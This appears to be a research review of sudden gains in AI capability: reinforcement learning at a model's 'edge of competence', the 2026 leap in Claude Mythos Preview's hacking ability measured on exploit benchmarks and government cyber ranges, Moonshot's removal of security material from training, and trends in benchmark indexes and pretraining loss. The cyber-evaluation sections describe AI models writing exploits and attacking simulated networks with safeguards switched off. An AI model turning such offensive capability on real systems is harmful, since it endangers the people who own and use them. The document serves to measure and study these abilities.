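Experiments on existing models cannot show how much of an ability came from pretraining, because outsiders rarely know what the pretraining data contained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating their own text and training small models on it from scratch.

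The text consisted of word problems about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The team varied the difficulty by changing the number of arithmetic operations in each problem. They first trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Each model then went through reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which excluded lucky guesses.

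On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems the models were trained on. This matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, reinforcement learning could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations did this most reliably. Before reinforcement learning, the models could solve these problems only some of the time, even with 128 attempts. Training on them also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the models had almost always failed before.

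Reinforcement learning therefore added to the model's abilities when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard but not impossible for it. The team calls this range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence" and advises developers to find it by choosing tasks that the model fails on its first attempt but solves at least once in many tries.

Yue and colleagues mostly studied tasks where pretraining had left little room for improvement, while Sun and colleagues chose the DELTA puzzles, which pretraining had not covered. These puzzles were at first beyond the model's edge of competence, and it solved none of them. It learned to solve them after getting partial credit or training on related puzzles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of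 tasks.

The effect of reinforcement learning can also depend on a very small share of the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models mainly on problems set in one context and added a varying number of simple two-operation problems set in another. They then applied reinforcement learning to both contexts. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second context when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that context. A developer who added that 1% for another reason could see an ability appear during reinforcement learning that the previous model lacked.

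Mid-training can prepare a model in the same way. The team used part of a fixed computing budget for continued next-token prediction near the edge of the models' competence, and the rest for reinforcement learning. These models did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Someone who sees a jump after reinforcement learning might therefore credit the rewards with a gain that also depended on earlier data.

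These models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the exact percentages will not generalize. But the conditions fit the experiments on larger models well, including Raoof and colleagues' result on software repair.

### Sudden rewards and smooth averages

Khatri and colleagues (2025) found that performance in large reinforcement learning runs follows a smooth, S-shaped curve as computation increases. This seems hard to reconcile with DELTA's long plateau and sudden rise. The difference may come from how varied the training problems are.

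DELTA's puzzle model was trained on a single family of problems, nearly all of which depended on the same idea that the model initially lacked, so it began to solve them at about the same time. A large training run normally mixes problems of many kinds and difficulties. If the model learns to solve each problem suddenly but at different times, mostly in the middle of the run, its average score rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again. Averaging can also hide jumps in pretraining loss.

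The average score can therefore rise smoothly while the model improves suddenly on particular problems. Training on a large mixture of problems can also make these sudden gains less likely, because the model rarely returns to any one hard problem and its few successes there are spread thinly over the run. Sun and colleagues found that problems with no initial successes can take hundreds or thousands of steps to learn. They recommend that developers track these problems separately, since easier ones otherwise dominate the average.

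## Was the 2026 leap in hacking ability trained for or a by-product?

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its ability to hack. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it had not explicitly trained the model for this ability, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check this, but several groups have since measured the jump, and another developer has reported what happened when it removed hacking material from a model's training.

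### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two abilities separately.

To measure ability with exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests.

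Models scored further below the maximum on newer tests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real flaws that developers have since repaired. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for 157 of them and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15. Including successes that used a different flaw from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36.

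A third test used 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. The size of that lead depends a good deal on the metric, because a single contract can hold millions of dollars and Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools, which may have left little to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very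 good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

A general gain in reliability could explain this unevenness more simply than training aimed at writing exploits. An exploit usually fails if any part of it is wrong, while a search for flaws can miss many and still succeed, so greater reliability would help more with exploits. The tests also differ, because no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code still left room for higher scores. The closest substitute is a private Anthropic test whose lowest level of success is to find a flaw and make the program crash. Mythos Preview did this 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

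### Partial credit for an attack

Most of these tests count only complete successes, so they could make a gradual improvement look sudden. ExploitBench is an exception. It covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and gives credit for 16 separate achievements on the way to full control.

All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the flaws, and Claude models had begun to get further than that with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did so for two flaws when using its developer's own software. Partial credit thus reveals progress before Mythos Preview that a pass-or-fail test would have missed, but the step up to Mythos Preview is still large.

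The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures both partial and complete success on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range named The Last Ones, in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

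The rise from 16 steps to 22 looks like ordinary progress, but the rise from no complete attacks to three in ten looks like a new ability. Neither figure shows the true size of the gain. TechInformed, reporting on a later evaluation of Kimi K3, notes that the later steps in such a range need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The six extra steps may therefore represent more progress than the first six.

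The network was also an easy target. It had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. They did better with more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, so they might have succeeded more often with a higher limit.

### A hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. The designers of the earlier ranges planted a route for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

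AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, of these two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. The test range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If the error affected all three models equally, it made the test easier but the comparison between them is still fair.

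A change from never succeeding to always succeeding is the most abrupt result a test can give, but small samples exaggerate it. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of ten runs, its true rate could still have been as high as 26%. For an attack made up of many equally reliable steps, going from 26% to 76% requires about a fivefold cut in errors per step, however many steps there are. Even on these assumptions, which favour the older model, it was a long way behind. The cut would be smaller if GPT-6 Astra was about to fail most of its unfinished runs.

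The two successful models also differed in speed and cost, which the pass rate doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed more than half the time. Part of the leap would then have seemed to come with the later model, so the choice of time limit, like the choice of metric, can change which release a jump appears in.

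Some of the change may have been in how the models approached the task. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This could be a new skill, but earlier ranges had a planted route, so models may have had less need to improvise.

### How far general improvement goes

If Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product, its other abilities should have improved at about the same time, and they did. Anthropic's documentation for the model describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and from 42.3% to 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Leaked solutions may account for some of the SWE-bench gain. Practice at hacking would not explain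 so large a gain in mathematics.

One possible cause is the model's size. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model is roughly on trend, given the time since the last release and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models.

Model size probably does not explain the whole leap, because Mythos Preview improved before its release. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, the April version later finished it in three of ten attempts, and no other model had finished it. The two checkpoints presumably have the same number of parameters, so training after the early one must have added a good deal of hacking ability. Whether that training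 included security exercises is not public.

Anthropic's statement does not settle whether the leap was trained for or a by-product. A developer can truthfully say that it did not explicitly train for hacking even if its coding data included reports of security flaws, or if some of its programming tasks involved fixing such flaws.

### Kimi with and without security material

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, comes closer to an experiment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the ability to find and exploit flaws rising steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security content in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

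Because anyone can download the finished model, Moonshot removed security-related material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this model with a version trained with that material, using its own test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives K3's score. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. The last column shows the success rate per attempt implied by each score, assuming all tasks were equally hard and K3 also had three attempts.

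| Model | Tasks solved | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% | 43% |

The version with security material scored 57 points higher than K3, and removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. The share is larger, more than a quarter, when measured per attempt, because allowing three attempts narrows the differences between high scores. Removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

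Security material helped, but most of the improvement remained without it. This supports Anthropic's account to the extent that it shows hacking ability can be largely a by-product. It also shows that the two explanations overlap. Maier writes that nobody had trained Kimi to hack on purpose, yet the reinforcement learning had included security tasks, and a model learns from a reward whether or not the developer was thinking about hacking.

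The comparison with K3 is weaker evidence. K3.1 Pro had far more post-training, so the 48-point gap between K3 and the filtered model reflects the combined effect of everything else that changed. Ordinary programming seems to have improved much less. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. The two scales are not comparable, but a modest gain in coding may have been enough to make many nearly working exploits succeed. Alternatively, the filtered model may have kept learning about security from material that the filter missed.

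K3 may also have been unusually weak at hacking for its general ability. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Fable blocks most security work, so a model trained on its outputs could have learned a lot about programming and little about exploits. If the accusation is true, some of K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking was catching up with its general ability.

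The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is better controlled, but it measures the effect of Moonshot's filter, not of all security material. Filters miss some material, and general code contains many unlabelled fixes for security flaws. K3 had also finished pretraining before the two versions were trained, so both could build on whatever it had already learned about security. As with Mythos Preview, the developer ran the test itself. With only one run of each version, it is unclear how much of the 9.5-point difference was due to chance.

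A cleaner experiment would train several pairs of models from scratch, excluding security material from every stage of one model's training in each pair, and compare both their ordinary programming and their hacking. If the filtered models programmed equally well but wrote almost no exploits, hacking would depend on security material. If they still wrote exploits, a developer could not prevent the ability by filtering alone without also making its models worse programmers.

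## Have frontier models jumped ahead of trend since 2024?

Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on hacking tests. Whether frontier models have also jumped ahead in general depends on the measure. Growth in the best-known index of benchmark scores sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between 2023 and late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026.

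### One scale from 41 benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because models tend to go from near zero to near the maximum score within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by Epoch AI combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, together with a number a for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

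1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on benchmarks from both sets. GPT-4 and a 2026 model can therefore be placed on one scale, even though the newer model's hardest benchmarks did not exist in 2023.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, models with ECI scores of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 would get about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The benchmark score rises fastest in the middle, even though each model is ten ECI points above the last. A jump on one benchmark can therefore occur while the ECI rises in a straight line. The ECI would depart from that line only if progress on many benchmarks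 sped up together.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the index to detect rapid accelerations, including any caused by AI systems taking over AI research.

### The break in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the non-reasoning and reasoning models that set a record on release. The line for non-reasoning models, which run from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14.

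On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the older line was at about 132.6. So reasoning models brought a one-off gain of nearly five points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, and faster progress afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether two lines were the right description by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated this. The data were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

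On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a clean break. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not targeted that setting with reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML data start only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

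Progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The timing alone also doesn't show how much of the speedup came from reasoning, because in the same months developers were doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation per answer.

Since the break, progress on the ECI has been steady. All 13 reasoning models that set a record are within 2.2 points of the trend line, which is less than two months of progress. Extended beyond the period it was fitted to, the line predicts a record of 165.3 on September 3, 2026, and the model OpenAI released that day scored 166.

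### OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025

The record-setting line hides differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist responded to the November 2026 debate in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, by drawing a separate line for each developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not. OpenAI's models held most of the records then, so its acceleration looked like the whole industry's. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company accelerated, so after its own acceleration it was again the faster of the two, and it caught up.

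So each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice, which would have made its progress four times as fast as in 2023.

Epoch AI's scores for individual models roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. The second figure depends heavily on Fable 5, though. Claude Opus 4.8 came out 12 days earlier and scored almost five points less. Ending the calculation at Opus 4.8 lowers the rate to 16 points a year, which would hardly count as an acceleration.

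With so few data points, a one-time jump to a new class of model looks the same as a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, but the two imply different futures. If Anthropic gained five points once and then continued at 13 a year, it would be 18 points above its starting level after a year. If it gained 22 points a year instead, it would be 22 points above that level, and the gap between the two forecasts would grow by nine points each year after that.

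### Has any training run brought a very large jump?

In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded that very large training runs had not yet produced a very large jump in capability. GPT-5's ECI of 150.0 was almost exactly on the trend line.

ECI scores over the next year mostly supported Greenblatt's view. Through August 2026, no release raised the record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress. The earlier step from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o to o1-mini was larger. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval ran from about three points below the trend line to five above it, so a model would have had to be roughly four months ahead of trend to exceed the interval.

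Two later results weaken the case for extending the conclusion. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was a large step for one company, although Fable 5 barely beat OpenAI's existing record. Mythos Preview's lead on hacking was even larger, but hacking is a narrow ability and the index averages over many. The strongest evidence of something unusual in 2026 came from a measure that does not involve benchmarks.

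### Thirteen base models

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the models' intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other training methods only harness it. On this view, the loss tracks the main source of progress more directly than any benchmark does.

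OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed collection of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays some of the figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. One of the recent models, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

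These differences are larger than they seem because they compound with each token. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the true text a probability more than three million times as high as GPT-4 does.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, plots the losses against release dates and fits two straight segments. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the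 trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast as the earlier one.

The ratio varies so much because its denominator, the earlier slope, is close to zero, so small changes in that slope change the ratio a great deal. The earlier segment is also better described as one large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, followed by a long plateau, than as a line. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

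GPT-4.5 is the exception on that plateau. This larger model, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. OpenAI had already shown that it could train a base model this good, so part of the steep fall in 2026 was OpenAI's main models catching up with GPT-4.5. Only the improvement beyond GPT-5.5 was new.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different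 texts, so the curves don't show whose base models are better.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI (described in Kinniment and colleagues' November update), shows a matching break. METR had some reason to expect one, since it thinks a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. The same is true of OpenAI's models alone. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. It rose at about the same rate between GPT-5.2 Pro and the September 2026 record, although the loss of the underlying base models was falling several times as fast as before.

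### Similar loss, very different models

Conversely, OpenAI's models improved enormously on benchmarks during the plateau, even though their base models hardly got better at predicting text.

| Earlier model | ECI | Later model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 18.3 |
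| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 21.0 |

GPT-4o and o3 are the most informative pair because they came out only 11 months apart. At the rate of progress before reasoning models, an 18-point gain would have taken about three years. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI makes its reasoning models by further training base models, such as GPT-4o, on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI doesn't disclose which base each reasoning model came from. But GPT-4o and o3 are both on the flat part of the curve, so their losses were probably close, and most of the 18 points must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

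OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so the loss curve cannot show this kind of progress. Writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower the loss either. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic. According to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning there greatly improved ECI scores but hardly changed the loss.

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. On this simple view, a company can make fast progress for a while on any of the three.

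How much comes from each is easier to estimate for models whose parameters are public, since anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted the equation

ECI = constant − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models' base versions predict text equally well and one model came out a year later, the later one should score about seven points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress did not come from lower loss. For OpenAI, nearly all of the progress between 2023 and 2025 seems to have come from sources other than lower loss. Ivanov warns that the open models' pattern may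 not apply to closed ones.

### Repaired pretraining and saved-up research

The most ordinary explanation for the steep drop in OpenAI's loss is that the company had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In about March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If researchers keep finding improvements that the company can't use in a full-sized run, the first successful run will include all of them, and the loss will drop suddenly even if research never sped up.

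OpenAI would also have had spare computing power by then. Its newest model in the data, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have come five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for one or more further increases in scale, possibly overlapping.

The account fits the plateau, which other explanations do not account for, and it fits the contrast with Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling and then changed course less sharply. The dates fit less well, because the improvement began with GPT-5.3, a version of which came out at the start of February, before Brockman described Spud. gw does not claim that the account is certain, and much of the evidence for it is industry gossip. It can be tested, however, because it predicts that OpenAI's loss will return to falling at roughly its old rate once the company has used up its backlog.

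### More computation

Some of the fall may reflect larger training runs. Under the scaling law for loss, if a company increases its training spending faster, its models' loss will fall faster, even with no change in method. GPT-4.5 is an example of this effect in OpenAI's own data.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used in training instead of the release date, but OpenAI has not published that graph. If all 13 models lay on one smooth curve, the break in February would come from a change in the amount of computation OpenAI used. If the 2026 models lay well below the curve set by the earlier ones, OpenAI would have found better methods.

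METR had more information about Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. That statement concerns Anthropic's benchmark scores, not its loss, and dprkay is unsure how much it rules out. It may rule out only that Anthropic's computing power began to double more quickly, and not that a single larger model, Mythos, produced a one-time jump.

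### AI speeding up AI research

If AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, progress should accelerate, and the improved systems should accelerate it further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test of whether this has begun. METR had access to internal evidence and used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes the company's unreleased models.

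METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, though METR cited no decisive evidence. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too.

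The unredacted comments support more than one explanation. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mention hiring, and one of them considers it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours an explanation that has nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

dprkay used Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph and found that the points also fit a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The ratio is 1.7 if the faster progress starts ten weeks after the first Mythos checkpoint, to allow time for the new model to affect research. dprkay's best guess is that progress was actually about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. But the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

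The timing makes it harder to attribute the faster progress to AI tools speeding up research. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, but Opus 4.5, the model that led many programmers to trust coding agents, came out in late November. Anthropic's staff presumably had it earlier, but researchers would still have needed time to learn to use it and to get their results into a finished model.

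For nostalgebraist, the main reason for doubt is that the two companies' accelerations look alike. People usually attribute OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were too weak at the time. Anthropic's progress doubled in much the same way a year later, so the simplest guess is that it had the same cause. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its acceleration. If the guess is right, Anthropic must have scaled up this training well after first using it.

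Comparing companies also tests whether AI assistance explains the acceleration, because they all now have capable agents. OpenAI's ECI scores did not rise faster in 2026, and neither did Google's. Google's best score rose from 144.6 to 153.1 between March and November 2025 and only to 157.1 by August 2026, although all its new entries after February were smaller models. If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, either something cancelled its effect at the other companies or Anthropic uses it much better. OpenAI's falling loss is the one sign of acceleration outside Anthropic, and catching up on pretraining can explain that too.

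### Errors in the measures

The shape of OpenAI's curve could also come from how the company measured it, according to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose half-life model appeared in an earlier section. One of his criticisms, as Ivanov reports it, is that OpenAI tested its models on code. Developers have been adding more code to their training data, so newer models may predict code better without predicting other text any better. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits.

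Ivanov's experiment is relevant to the first criticism. Ivanov measured the open models' losses on three mixtures of recent text: code, web pages and miscellaneous documents. Models that did well on one mixture did well on the others, and the main result barely changed with the choice of mixture. So for open models, code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But OpenAI may have shifted its data further towards code than the open models' developers did, and only a second curve on ordinary prose could show whether it did.

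Differences in how models divide text into tokens may also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a smaller vocabulary than GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 per token on a 1,000-token file, or 910 nats in total. If a new vocabulary turns the file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 0.96 per token. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. Such an error could hide improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter than it was. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless the vocabulary changed again.

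Benchmark indexes could conceal a break. As dprkay notes, researchers design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and developers train with the benchmarks in mind. If models suddenly improve, harder tests soon follow, and their estimated difficulty determines how many points the improvement is worth. This may push the ECI toward a straight line. If so, the lack of a break in 2026 is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears. However, the index did bend in 2024, so the effect can't be strong enough to hide every break.

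### Better use of output tokens

On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation consistent with both measures. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how well they turn additional output tokens into better results. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI let models use tokens freely, so they reflect both kinds of progress, while the loss reflects only base-model quality. OpenAI's models have relied on the two kinds of progress in different proportions over time.

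Suppose OpenAI's models gain 15 points on the ECI in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 14 points come from better use of tokens and one from better base models. In 2026, seven come from better use of tokens and eight from better base models. The ECI rises in a straight line even though the base models improve eight times as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

This would also explain GPT-4o and o3, since o3 reasons at length and GPT-4o does not. But it requires a coincidence, in which gains from using tokens slowed just as gains from pretraining picked up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved some of its limited researchers and computers from one task to the other, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. METR published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and describes it only as a possible explanation.

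An index that gave every model the same small number of output tokens could test this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the index should show little acceleration in 2024 and clear acceleration in 2026. WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no tools, roughly approximates such an index, and progress on it did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI published that result in April 2026, too early to show whether progress has sped up since.

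## Can a sudden gain be predicted before it happens?

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted power laws to smaller models and used them to predict GPT-4's performance before it had finished training. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss and its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Both forecasts were accurate overall, but smaller models could already solve some of the HumanEval problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On the Hindsight Neglect task, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so trends from smaller models would have been misleading.

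A sudden gain is harder to forecast because the smaller models all score at or near chance, and researchers can't tell from flat scores when performance will rise. They have tried several ways to get more information from small models.

### From computation to loss to score

The most common method has two steps. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a standard version:

loss = α × C^(−β) + γ

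score = a × σ(b × (loss − m)) + c

Here C is the training computation and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score starts at c, the score from guessing, and is halfway through its rise when the loss reaches m. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the first formula to their losses and the second to their scores, and then use the formulas to predict a larger model's loss and score.

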